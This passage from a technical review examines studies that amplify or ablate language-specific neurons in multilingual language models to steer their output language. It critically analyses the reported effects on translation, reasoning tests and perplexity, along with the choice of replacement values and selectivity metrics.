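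Kim and colleagues also trained just 100 early-layer Korean neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, using worked solutions that moved from English through a mixture of the two languages to Korean. The model's accuracy on Korean school mathematics rose from 57.5% to 74.9%, close to its 79.5% in English, while its scores on general English tests hardly changed. Because the adjustment was so small, the model probably already had most of the mathematical skill but had trouble applying it to problems in Korean. Further training of the whole model on the same solutions raised accuracy almost as much, to 74.5%, so the improvement doesn't require limiting training to these neurons.

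## What does amplifying a language's neurons do to other languages and tasks?

Engineers want a model that writes in the language the user asked for and is otherwise unchanged, and amplification comes closer to this than ablation does. In most experiments, test scores in a language stay roughly the same when that language's own neurons are amplified. Amplifying another language's neurons lowers scores on commonsense tests by several points. When the prompt already names the language, amplification helps much less and sometimes makes the output worse.

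### The first steering results

Tang and colleagues tried amplification on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which often answered the Vicuna questions in the wrong language. They set each language's LAPE neurons to their average activations for that language.

| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, before | 87% | 73% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
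| Right language, after | 99% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Content grade, before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Content grade, after | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

Amplification produced many more answers in the right language, but its effect on the grades is harder to interpret. Ablating random neurons had changed grades by as much as 0.26, so only the Spanish gain of 0.51 is clearly larger than noise, and the small loss in Vietnamese could be chance. For Indonesian, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99%, but the grade rose by only 0.12, perhaps because GPT-4 had already given decent grades to sensible answers in other languages.

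Tang and colleagues also made a model answer a Spanish question in Chinese by zeroing its Spanish neurons and amplifying its Chinese ones. The question was about managing time, and the answer was fluent Chinese except for its first word, the English word "Time". They didn't measure how amplifying one language's neurons affects the model's performance in other languages.

### Replacing an activation or adding to it

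Later studies replace a neuron's activation with its mean, median or maximum on the target language, or add the mean to the current value. Addition preserves how the activation varies from token to token, so any role the neuron has in processing the sentence's content can survive.

Gurgurov and colleagues compared addition and replacement on Llama-3.1-8B, using six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in 21 languages. They tried to make the model answer in a different language from the question. With the widest selection of neurons (the lowest-entropy 5%), addition succeeded 43% of the time and replacement 33%. When they also zeroed the neurons for the question's language, the rates rose to 55% and 43%.

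They suggest that addition did better because it disturbs the model less. But addition also raises a neuron's activation more than replacement does whenever the neuron is already active, so the higher success rate could just reflect stronger amplification. A third method in the same experiment, which helps to separate these explanations, adds the difference between a neuron's mean activation on the target language and its mean on the other 20 languages. On text in one of those other languages, this should bring the average activation to about the same level as replacement, but keep the variation between tokens. It succeeded 51% of the time when the neurons for the question's language were set to zero, so keeping the variation seems to help.

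The comparison covers only which language the answers are in, and the answers are very short. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and fluency of the forced answers still need more rigorous evaluation.

### A score for steering

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of amplification, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*. They used LAPE to select neurons for 18 languages, including Swahili, Quechua and Haitian Creole, in a small and a larger version of each of three models: Qwen2.5, Gemma2 and SeaLLMs-v3, which specialises in Southeast Asian languages. The models have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

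To compare replacement values, they gave the three smaller models incomplete factual statements such as "Dublin is the capital city of". For each statement, they subtracted the log probability of the answer in the statement's own language from that of the answer in the target language. Their Language Steering Shift score is the share of statements for which amplification increased this difference.

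Replacing a neuron's activation with its highest average over any one sentence of target-language text scored highest, at 92%. Using the median of its sentence averages instead scored 91%, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

Values taken from the test sentence worked less well. For example, replacing the activations of Tamil neurons with their maximum in the Indonesian test sentence scored only 1% in Qwen2.5. This makes sense because Tamil neurons are barely active on Indonesian text, so even their maximum there is low.

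A model can get a high score without switching languages. Suppose amplification lowers the probability of the English answer from 60% to 59% and raises that of the Chinese answer from 0.1% to 0.2%. The statement counts as a success, although the English answer is still almost 300 times as probable.

Rahmanisa and colleagues also found that zeroing the English neurons on Indonesian statements shifted the score toward English for between 84% and 100% of statements, although it should make English answers less likely. This is probably because an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation, so setting it to zero raises it. When they instead set each neuron to a low value from its own range (its 10th percentile), the figure dropped to between 5% and 34%.

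### Commonsense and factual questions

Rahmanisa and colleagues then ran all six models on three tests, using the highest sentence average. In XWinograd, the model chooses which of two nouns an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in XCOPA it chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. Include-lite has four-option questions from academic and professional exams, some of them about regional knowledge. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers amplified the neurons of the test's language or of another language.

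| Model | XWinograd, own | XWinograd, other | XCOPA, own | XCOPA, other | Include-lite, own | Include-lite, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | +1.3 | −6.7 | −0.4 | −5.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | −0.8 | −6.8 | −0.2 | −3.2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | −7.2 | −0.2 | −6.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.2 | −3.4 | 0.0 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemma2 9B | +0.3 | −5.5 | +0.1 | −2.2 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
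| Gemma2 2B | +0.2 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.3 | −1.0 |

The losses from amplifying another language are larger than they look, because random guessing scores 50% on a two-option test. A model that started at 75% and lost 7 points would lose more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The smaller models probably started closer to 50%, which may be why they usually lost less.

Results for individual languages varied. Gains in the language whose neurons were amplified reached 10% in a few cases, and on XCOPA, languages with little training data, such as Quechua, Swahili, Estonian and Tamil, were the most likely to gain. On the same test, amplifying the Italian, Indonesian, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese neurons harmed performance in other languages more than in their own.

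These results don't show that amplification damages reasoning. Researchers usually score XWinograd and XCOPA by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two pieces of text in the test language. Amplifying the Russian neurons lowers the probability of French words in general, which could make the comparison between two French options less reliable even if the model's reasoning is undamaged.

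Scores on Include-lite moved by about a point or less, which is encouraging for factual knowledge. But the test's format may partly explain the small change. On exam questions like these, a model normally only has to choose a letter, so a push toward Russian words interferes less.

In every model, amplifying the English neurons lowered XWinograd accuracy. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these neurons may play a role in reasoning. That's possible, but a strong push toward English would also lower the score by making French or Japanese options improbable. One could test between these explanations by amplifying the English neurons on an English reasoning test, where a push toward English should do no harm by itself.

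Similarly, amplifying a language's own neurons slightly lowered perplexity in most languages, while amplifying another language's neurons tended to raise it. The similarity between languages poorly predicted the size of the harm. For example, amplifying the Malay neurons didn't lower perplexity in Indonesian, but amplifying the French neurons could lower it in English.

### Translation with and without a named language

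Rahmanisa and colleagues also had the models translate from English with two kinds of prompt. One named the language ("Translate from English to Indonesian") and the other asked only for a translation "into the target language", so that amplification was the only clue to which language they wanted. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Here are some of the scores before and after they amplified the target language's neurons:

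| Model and target language | Language named | Language not named |
|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 30.5 → 29.1 | 0.3 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Turkish | 23.6 → 28.3 | 0.7 → 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Malay | 16.1 → 15.9 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Gemma2 9B, Turkish | 32.7 → 26.7 | 0.2 → 4.6 |
| Gemma2 9B, Dutch | 21.1 → 18.4 | 0.2 → 0.3 |

In the best cases, amplification did almost as well as naming the language in the prompt. A model that can translate into French at 25 BLEU with its French neurons fixed at an unusually high value must still have most of its translation ability. But when the prompt named the language, there was little left to gain, and scores fell in 66 of the 96 combinations of model and language. Most of these losses were under one point, and the largest were in Gemma2 9B, which lost 6 points in Turkish and 4 in French.

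Gemma2's results also show that a high steering score can come with little improvement in translation. In the 2-billion-parameter version, amplifying the Thai neurons on English statements gave a steering score of 100%. But when the translation prompt didn't name Thai, the same amplification raised BLEU only from 0.45 to 0.51, compared with 8.4 for an unmodified model whose prompt named Thai.

Amplifying a related language's neurons sometimes helped too. In the smallest Qwen2.5, translations into Indonesian improved when the Malay neurons were amplified, and translations into Portuguese improved when the French or Italian ones were. This could be transfer between languages, but shared vocabulary may also explain it. Malay and Indonesian have many words in common, so a model that wrote Malay would get some credit when BLEU compared its output with an Indonesian reference.

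### Gains from related languages

Gurgurov and colleagues report more favourable results. They added each language's mean activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, then tested translation, question answering (XQuAD), reading comprehension (Belebele) and inference between sentences (XNLI). For most pairs of languages, performance either stayed the same or improved by up to 10–20%. Amplifying Romance or Germanic neurons consistently helped other languages of the same family. Translation and question answering improved most reliably, while results on the other two tests were mixed, with some losses when the languages were distant.

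Some of these gains may have little to do with language skill. Hindi and Urdu scores improved after almost any amplification, even of neurons for unrelated languages, which Gurgurov and colleagues attribute to polysemantic neurons. But before any intervention, Llama-3.1 scored only 13% on XNLI in Urdu and 29% in Hindi, below the 33% expected from guessing. As with Mistral's Russian scores on everyday knowledge, some answers were probably rejected because of their format, so anything that moved the model toward the right format would raise its score.

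Mistral-Nemo scored between 33% and 35% on XNLI in all 15 languages, so we can learn almost nothing from that test about what the model can do. There was also no control with random neurons, so we can't tell whether any disturbance of the same size would help Urdu.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Rahmanisa and colleagues | Gurgurov and colleagues |
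|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) |
| New activation | Highest sentence average on the target language | Current value plus the target language's mean |
| Neurons selected | Lowest-entropy 1% | Lowest-entropy 1% to 5% |
| Tests | Commonsense, exams, translation | Translation, question answering, comprehension, inference |

Rahmanisa and colleagues probably raised each neuron's activation more than Gurgurov and colleagues did. A Japanese neuron is nearly inactive on French text, so adding its mean brings it to about its usual level for Japanese, while using the highest sentence average puts it well above that. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Rahmanisa and colleagues got similar, if weaker, results with the median. Gurgurov and colleagues also changed more neurons. In Llama-3.1, widening the selection from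 1% to 5% increases the Japanese set from 638 neurons to 2,286.

The choice of language pairs matters more. The large average losses on XWinograd and XCOPA come mostly from pairs of unrelated languages, whereas the clearest gains in the other study are between languages in the same family, which share many neurons. Most of the Swedish neurons in Llama-3.1 are also Danish neurons, so if amplifying them improves results on a Danish test, the gain comes mostly from amplifying Danish itself. Rahmanisa and colleagues also sometimes found gains from amplifying the language being tested.

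The studies disagree about translation when the prompt names the target language. Gurgurov and colleagues found that amplifying that language typically helped, while Rahmanisa and colleagues found small losses in most cases. Differences in how well the models translated before amplification could explain this. The published heat map of translation gains is for Mistral-Nemo, whose unmodified score for Swedish was 6.9 BLEU, compared with 21.7 for Llama-3.1. A score that low suggests Mistral-Nemo often failed to produce proper Swedish, even when asked. If so, both sets of results could be explained by amplification helping when a model isn't already producing the right language and doing little otherwise.

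### Chat models that already know which language to use

Under that rule, amplification should work well on chat models that ignore an instruction to answer in, say, Japanese. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* and got disappointing results.

Xie and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models: two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM. They prompted the models in English to respond in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi or Indonesian. The tasks were answering general questions from the Dolly dataset and summarising news articles. They selected 2,000 neurons per language with the average-precision method of Kojima and colleagues, because it had done slightly better than LAPE in a trial. They then replaced these neurons' activations with the target-language median.

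They report that the share of answers in an unwanted language fell by only 0.83% on average, but the 48 changes in their main table average about −2.5 percentage points. Most of that drop comes from two results for BLOOMZ in Japanese. Without them, the average is about −0.8 points. Unwanted output increased in 13 of the 48 cases.

| Model and task | Unwanted language, before | After |
|---|---|---|
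| BLOOMZ, Japanese questions | 72% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B, Chinese questions | 14% | 7% |
| Llama-2 7B, Japanese summaries | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2 13B, Chinese summaries | 18% | 31% |
| BLOOMZ, Indonesian summaries | 13% | 34% |

The smaller Llama-2 wrote all its Japanese summaries in the wrong language, and amplification fixed only 2% of them, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the small effect. English prompts and chat training centred on English may create a preference for English that is too strong for amplifying these neurons to overcome.

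The small averages also combine changes in both directions. On the Japanese questions, amplification moved 20% of the smaller Llama-2's answers into Japanese and another 16% into a wrong language. Changing the number of neurons didn't reliably help. Going from 100 neurons to 2,000 cut BLOOMZ's unwanted output in Japanese summaries from 85% to 49%, but raised the larger Llama-2's unwanted output in Chinese summaries from 18% to 29%.

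### Changes in content

Amplification changed the content of answers even when their language stayed the same. Xie and colleagues used BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare each answer before and after amplification, and counted a score below 0.8 as a substantial change. For Llama-3 on the Japanese questions, 315 of 400 answers changed in content but stayed in the same language. They conclude that language and content are entangled in these neurons.

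This conclusion may be too strong. A harmless paraphrase could fall below the 0.8 threshold. The models also always chose the most probable token, so a tiny disturbance that changes one word can change the rest of the answer. Changing random neurons might have had much the same effect, but the study did not include that control.

In a comparison with reference answers, which is more informative about quality, 19% of Llama-3's Japanese answers got closer to the reference in meaning, 18% got further away and 63% stayed about the same. The answers changed a lot without getting worse on average. For an engineer, that's still a side effect, because the intervention was meant to fix the language but altered four answers in five.

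### Why the language often stays the same

To find out why so few answers switched, Xie and colleagues looked at the 20 most probable tokens at each step of generation. They recorded how many of these tokens were in the target language and how high the best of them ranked, with and without amplification. They classified the change at each step as

- upward, if the best target-language token moved up, or kept its rank while the number of such tokens increased;
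- a trade-off, if the best one moved down but the number increased;
- downward, if the best one moved down with no increase in number, or kept its rank while the number fell.

In the smaller Llama-2's Japanese summaries, upward changes were by far the most common. Amplification therefore worked as intended, but often not enough to make the Japanese token the most likely one. If a Japanese token goes from 10% to 30% and the competing English token drops from 70% to 50%, the model still writes the English word.

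This also explains how a steering score can exceed 90% while the output barely changes. The score of Rahmanisa and colleagues counts any shift in relative probability, whereas Xie and colleagues checked the language of the finished answer. They suggest combining amplification with other ways of choosing tokens, such as random sampling at a higher temperature, which makes lower-ranked tokens more likely to be chosen. But that would also make unwanted tokens more likely, and they note that higher temperatures worsen language confusion.

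### Removing the neurons shared with English

Shared neurons are another possible reason for the weak effect. If some of the "Japanese" neurons also support English, amplifying them would strengthen English as well as Japanese. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the summarization experiment, leaving out the target-language neurons that also belonged to English and setting the English neurons to zero.

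Amplifying the neurons mostly made results worse. In Chinese summaries, unwanted output rose from 4% to 38% for Llama-3 and from 29% to 55% for the larger Llama-2 model. In Japanese, it rose from 49% to 60% for BLOOMZ and hardly changed for the other three models.

The experiment both left out the shared neurons and zeroed the English ones, so it can't show that the shared neurons were useful. The overlap is typically below 5%, so leaving those neurons out should have only a small effect. Zeroing the English neurons is the more likely cause of the result, because the prompts were in English and a model that reads English badly may miss the instruction to answer in Chinese. Leaving out the shared neurons without changing the English ones would show whether the shared neurons were useful.

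### Amplifying learned features instead of neurons

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) designed Neural FOXP2, a method to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. They argue that single neurons mix too many functions to be good targets, so they trained sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Karne used, and edited the resulting features instead.

1. They selected features that were more active on Hindi sentences than on the same sentences in English, and that raised the probability of Hindi tokens when they increased them slightly.
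2. They found the main directions in which those features change between English and Hindi, and a range of layers where these directions were strong and stable.
3. In those layers, they pushed the features in the Hindi direction and subtracted a component associated with English.

The study's main measure is the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens over the first three tokens of an answer, for prompts that don't clearly ask for a particular language. The study also measured spillover into Spanish. Unlike most studies of amplification, it includes a control that applies the same edit to an equal number of random features.

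| Change to the model | Hindi minus English | Spillover into Spanish | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prompt asks for the language | −0.23 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Random features | −0.49 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Edit outside the chosen layers | −0.34 | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Full method | +0.30 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

Changing random features barely moved the model toward Hindi, so the effect depends on which features the method changes. The low spillover is harder to judge. The random edit produced a spillover of 0.08, more than the full method did, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little. Hindi and Spanish are also easy to keep apart, because they are only distantly related and use different scripts. Marathi, which shares Hindi's script, would be a harder test.

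Saha and colleagues say in their abstract that the method improves translation, question answering, inference and summarisation, but the combined task score fell by 0.01. They also describe the main results as what the method "is expected" to achieve, so it is unclear how well completed experiments support them. They mention a comparison with LAPE neurons, but their results table has no row for it, so the study doesn't show whether features have fewer side effects than neurons.

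## How much of the damage comes from the method?

In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE assigns 619 neurons to Spanish, and the method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* assigns 616. Zeroing the LAPE neurons raises the negative log-likelihood of Spanish Wikipedia text by 0.066, which multiplies its perplexity by 1.07. Replacing the activations of the distribution-aware neurons with their averages on other languages raises it by 1.843, which multiplies perplexity by 6.3. The second increase in negative log-likelihood is 28 times the first, although the model and test text are the same and the neuron counts are nearly equal.

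The large effect requires both changes of method. With the LAPE neurons, using the averages instead of zero raises the damage only from 0.066 to 0.075. Switching to the distribution-aware neurons while still using zero raises it from 0.066 to 0.165. Because the two changes have a much larger effect together, no single figure can express the share of the damage that comes from the method. But choices like these can change the size of the damage tenfold and determine whether other languages seem to be harmed at all.

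### Is zero an "off" state?

In *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the performance of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in languages with little training data by editing or fine-tuning the neurons specific to those languages. They found no worthwhile gains on XNLI or XQuAD, though Gurgurov and colleagues did report gains in the same two models. Mondal and colleagues also argue that setting a neuron to zero does not truly switch it off, because doing so raised perplexity while task scores held up.

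Their own results only partly support this. XNLI scores barely moved, but when they zeroed LAPE neurons, the share of Chinese XQuAD answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 56% to 33% in Llama and from 47% to 14% in Mistral. XQuAD requires a written answer, while XNLI requires only a label. An answer in Traditional characters, like the Everest answer from LLaMA-2, would fail an exact match against a Simplified reference even if the model had understood the passage. Scores seem to have held up only where the task required little or no writing in Chinese.

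Even if both scores had held up, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Perplexity depends on how well the model predicts every word, so a model could get much worse at choosing between Chinese synonyms without getting worse at sorting sentence pairs into three categories.

Switching a neuron off can mean making it contribute nothing, or giving it the value it normally takes when the pattern it responds to is absent. Zeroing the gate value always does the first, but not always the second. The distribution-aware method finds 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other six languages tested. Most of these neurons are nearly inactive on English text, so zeroing them leaves them close to their usual English values and raises English negative log-likelihood by only 0.011. Setting them to their averages on the other languages raises it by 1.466.

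Zeroing these neurons might harm French more than English, because on French text it would move them from about 0.69 to a value they normally take on English text. If French got worse as a result, the impact matrix would show this as spillover from the English neurons, even though the replacement value caused it.

### How a replacement value can do harm by itself

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm from ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the original activation carried. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value. That value may make the model treat the text as if it were a different text, or it may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed and push later layers into states that never occurred in training.

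Any fixed replacement value deletes all the information in an activation, because the value no longer depends on the text. If one fixed value does more harm than another, the difference must be due to spoofing, where the replacement misleads the model with a false signal. For the 188 English neurons, that difference is 1.455 out of 1.466, or 99% of the damage. If anything, zero deletes more than other values, since a neuron with a non-zero gate still passes on its content value $b_j$. The figure of 1.466 therefore measures the harm from spoofing, and is almost no evidence of how much English depends on information from these neurons.

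The false signal does carry information about language, though. In a steering test, the researchers gave the model English text, set English neurons to their average values on other languages, and set another language's neurons to their average values on that language. The model continued in the intended language 75% of the time with the English neurons that average below zero on English text, compared with 1% with the English neurons identified by LAPE.

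Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the constant that does the least harm, adjusting it gradually as in training a network. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zeroing and 33% as much as using the average. By this measure, about nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component was spoofing. These components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the percentages may be quite different for sets of neurons. None of the studies of language-specific neurons discussed so far uses the method.

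These results seem to conflict on whether setting neurons to zero or to an average is more damaging. Researchers usually consider zero more damaging, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why. All the components of a transformer read from and write to the same running vector, so deleting even an irrelevant component's usual contribution can push later components outside their normal range. In that paper, the average comes from text like the test text, but in the language experiments it comes from *other* languages, so it's a typical value for the wrong kind of text. Mean ablation can therefore be less damaging than zeroing or much more damaging, depending on which text is averaged.

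The table shows the rise in negative log-likelihood for each target language in Llama-3.1-8B, on Wikipedia text:

| Target language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, other-language average | Distribution-aware, zero | Distribution-aware, other-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
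| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

The replacement value can even change which language is damaged more. Zeroing the distribution-aware neurons does five times as much damage to Japanese as to Spanish, but replacing their values with other-language averages does more damage to Spanish than to Japanese.

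Changing the replacement value quadruples the damage for French and raises it elevenfold for Spanish, although the paper describes the two values as giving fairly similar results for every language except English. The Spanish increase is odd because the Spanish neurons' average activation on other languages is −0.01, almost zero. Presumably, most of the damage comes from a few of the 616 neurons whose activations on other languages are far from zero.

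The choice of method also affects spillover ratios, which divide the damage a language suffers from ablating another language's neurons by the damage from ablating its own. Suppose that ablating the French neurons raises English negative log-likelihood by 0.006. The ratio is 0.55 if ablating English's own neurons raises it by 0.011, and 0.004 if ablating them raises it by 1.466. The same 0.006 increase therefore looks like severe spillover in the first case and almost none in the second.

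Verma and colleagues set neurons to zero in their word-order experiment but to another language's average values in their script experiment, so we can't tell from the 4.3-fold and 7.7-fold increases in Hindi perplexity which group of neurons matters more.

As a control, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced damaged weights in a small Google model with either zero or the average weight of the whole matrix, and the results were very similar. This is weak evidence that the replacement value doesn't matter, because the average was close to zero compared with the weights it replaced. The result also may not apply to activations, because their normal values depend on the language, while weights are the same for every text.

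### Ordinary values in an impossible combination

Replacement values that are each normal on their own can also be abnormal in combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose that on real text, the activations of two neurons, plotted relative to their averages, always stay within a circle of radius 1. One text gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first text with the second neuron's value from the second text gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs on real text. They prove that combining values this way eventually produces points outside nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

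Amplification experiments likely have this problem. Rahmanisa and colleagues set each neuron to the highest average activation it reached on any single sentence. Different Japanese neurons may peak on different sentences, so setting them all to their peaks at once produces a combination that probably never occurs in Japanese.

An abnormal state isn't necessarily harmful. Grant and colleagues call it harmless when the change doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" when it triggers pathways that normal text doesn't activate. The model may then behave as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that interactions between replaced activations distort the results more as the replacements get further from normal values. This is a particular concern for Gurgurov and colleagues'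 fallback experiment, which uses extreme negative values.

However, the distance that activations are moved doesn't by itself explain the large losses in the table. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* includes a control that used the same number of random neurons from the same layers and moved each one as far from its usual value, in standard deviations, as the selected neurons had moved. Over three random draws, the average damage to the target language was 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. Other languages also lost 0.013, so changing random neurons didn't harm the target more than the others. The damage depends on which neurons the researchers change, though some of it may still come from the false signal those neurons carry.

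### Do larger sets spill over more?

Enlarging a set also adds weaker candidates, and the overlap between LAPE and the distribution-aware method shows how much these matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, both methods select 989 neurons for the same model and languages, and LAPE selects another 3,598 that the distribution-aware method leaves out of its single-language sets. Here is the average rise in negative log-likelihood when the researchers replaced each group with other-language averages:

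| Neurons replaced | Number | Target language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Selected by LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |

More than three-quarters of the neurons LAPE selects do less than half as much damage to the target language as the rest, but about twenty times as much to other languages. Much of the damage that LAPE sets cause to other languages in this model therefore comes from neurons that a stricter method would leave out.

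The distribution-aware method puts neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese in a separate category. That leaves only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and replacing them barely affects the model's Chinese. A researcher who wants to disable Chinese would have to ablate the shared neurons too, which would also damage Japanese. The method does less damage to other languages partly because it doesn't count these shared neurons as Chinese.

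In this study, the choice of neurons matters more than their number. The researchers enlarged the whole selection in SmolLM3-3B, a small 2025 model from Hugging Face, from 3,885 neurons to 12,444. For the single-language sets, average damage to the target language rose only from 1.47 to 1.64, and damage to other languages stayed below 0.02. The selectivity score for the whole selection fell from 146 to 69, but LAPE sets of the same total sizes scored 10 and 8. All these scores were measured by replacing neuron activations with other-language averages, which suits the distribution-aware method, so they may exaggerate its advantage.

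Most studies test only one intervention size. In the writing test from *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, for example, ablating 100 output-side neurons instead of 1,000 might have produced less gibberish and more orderly changes of language, or no effect at all.

### CRANE: selecting neurons by their contribution to the output

CRANE, the method from Le and Li, counts each column of the feed-forward weight matrices as a neuron and selects neurons in four steps:

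1. Run the model on many texts in each language.
2. For each text, start from the score of the output and pass it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer. A neuron's share is its relevance for that text.
3. For each neuron and language, compute the kurtosis of its relevance scores, $\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]/\sigma^4$. This is high when the scores are usually close to their average but occasionally far from it.
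4. Select neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language and low for the others.

CRANE starts from neurons' contributions to the output, but it doesn't simply select the neurons that contribute most. Kurtosis doesn't measure the size of a contribution, since multiplying every relevance score by ten leaves it unchanged. It is also higher for neurons that matter rarely. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half of all Vietnamese texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. If its relevance is 1 on only one text in a hundred, its kurtosis is 98.

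To compare sets of neurons, Le and Li define a selectivity score called LangSpec-F1. If $\Delta_t$ is the target language's loss, $\Delta_o$ is the largest loss in any other language, and $S_t$ is the target's original score, then

$$P = \frac{\Delta_t}{\Delta_t + \Delta_o}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_t}{S_t}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is higher when the other languages lose less accuracy, and $R$ is higher when the target language loses more. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 14.9 points, from 37.2% to 22.3%. The largest loss in another language was 10.6 points, in English. So $P = 14.9/25.5 = 0.58$, $R = 14.9/37.2 = 0.40$, and the score is 0.47. This is the highest score in the multiple-choice tests, even though English lost more than two-thirds as many points as Vietnamese.

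The method failed for Chinese. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered performance in Chinese by 1.6 points, English by 2.1 and Vietnamese by 3.8, for a score of 0.08. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered performance in Chinese by 3.1 points and gave a score of 0.15. The differences are small and might be due to chance, but if so, the Chinese neurons are no more specific to Chinese than random ones.

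An ablation can score high without being selective. If it reduced the model to guessing in all three languages, accuracy on these four-option tests would fall to about 25%. With English as the target, the score would then be 0.53, well above the 0.33 for CRANE's English neurons. This is because English starts with the highest accuracy and so would drop the most, which the formula counts as selectivity.

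### Did the other languages keep most of their ability?

Le and Li say that ablation preserves performance in other languages "to a substantial extent". To test this claim, it helps to measure each loss as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. English accuracy was 45.8% before ablation, an advantage of 20.8 points, so a loss of 10.6 points removes about half of it. The table gives these shares, calculated from the published accuracies:

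| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 53% | 69% | 75% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 51% | 67% | 122% |
| CRANE, Chinese | 10% | 16% | 31% |
| Random, as many as the English set | 16% | 30% | 4% |
| Random, as many as the Vietnamese set | 4% | 21% | 10% |
| Random, as many as the Chinese set | 10% | 31% | 10% |

The claim doesn't hold in this model. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons removed half of the advantage in English and two-thirds in Chinese. Zeroing the English neurons removed a larger share in Chinese and Vietnamese than in English.

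Results from the chat version of the same model are more favourable, at least for Vietnamese. Le and Li zeroed the same neurons they had selected in the base model. Zeroing the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 12.0 points, but English by only 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. The damage was much more selective than in the base model, yet the selectivity score fell from 0.47 to 0.43 because the Vietnamese loss was a smaller share of the original Vietnamese accuracy.

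Le and Li also had GPT-4o grade the chat model's written answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade from 7.0 to 4.9 and the Chinese grade from 6.8 to 5.5, and left English almost unchanged. Zeroing the English neurons lowered English from 8.0 to 5.9, but Vietnamese fell further, from 7.0 to 3.2. CRANE seems to have found neurons that are fairly specific to Vietnamese in the chat model. Its "English" neurons look more like neurons the model needs for every language, and it may need them more for other languages than for English.

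### Low scores and mismatched tests

The Vietnamese share in the table exceeds 100% because accuracy ended up slightly below the guessing level. A model that is already guessing can't get reliably worse, so any further damage to its Vietnamese wouldn't show up in the scores. The same limit hides spillover into Chinese, which lost 6.5 points compared with 14.9 for Vietnamese, but could have lost only about ten because its accuracy was just 34.7% before ablation.

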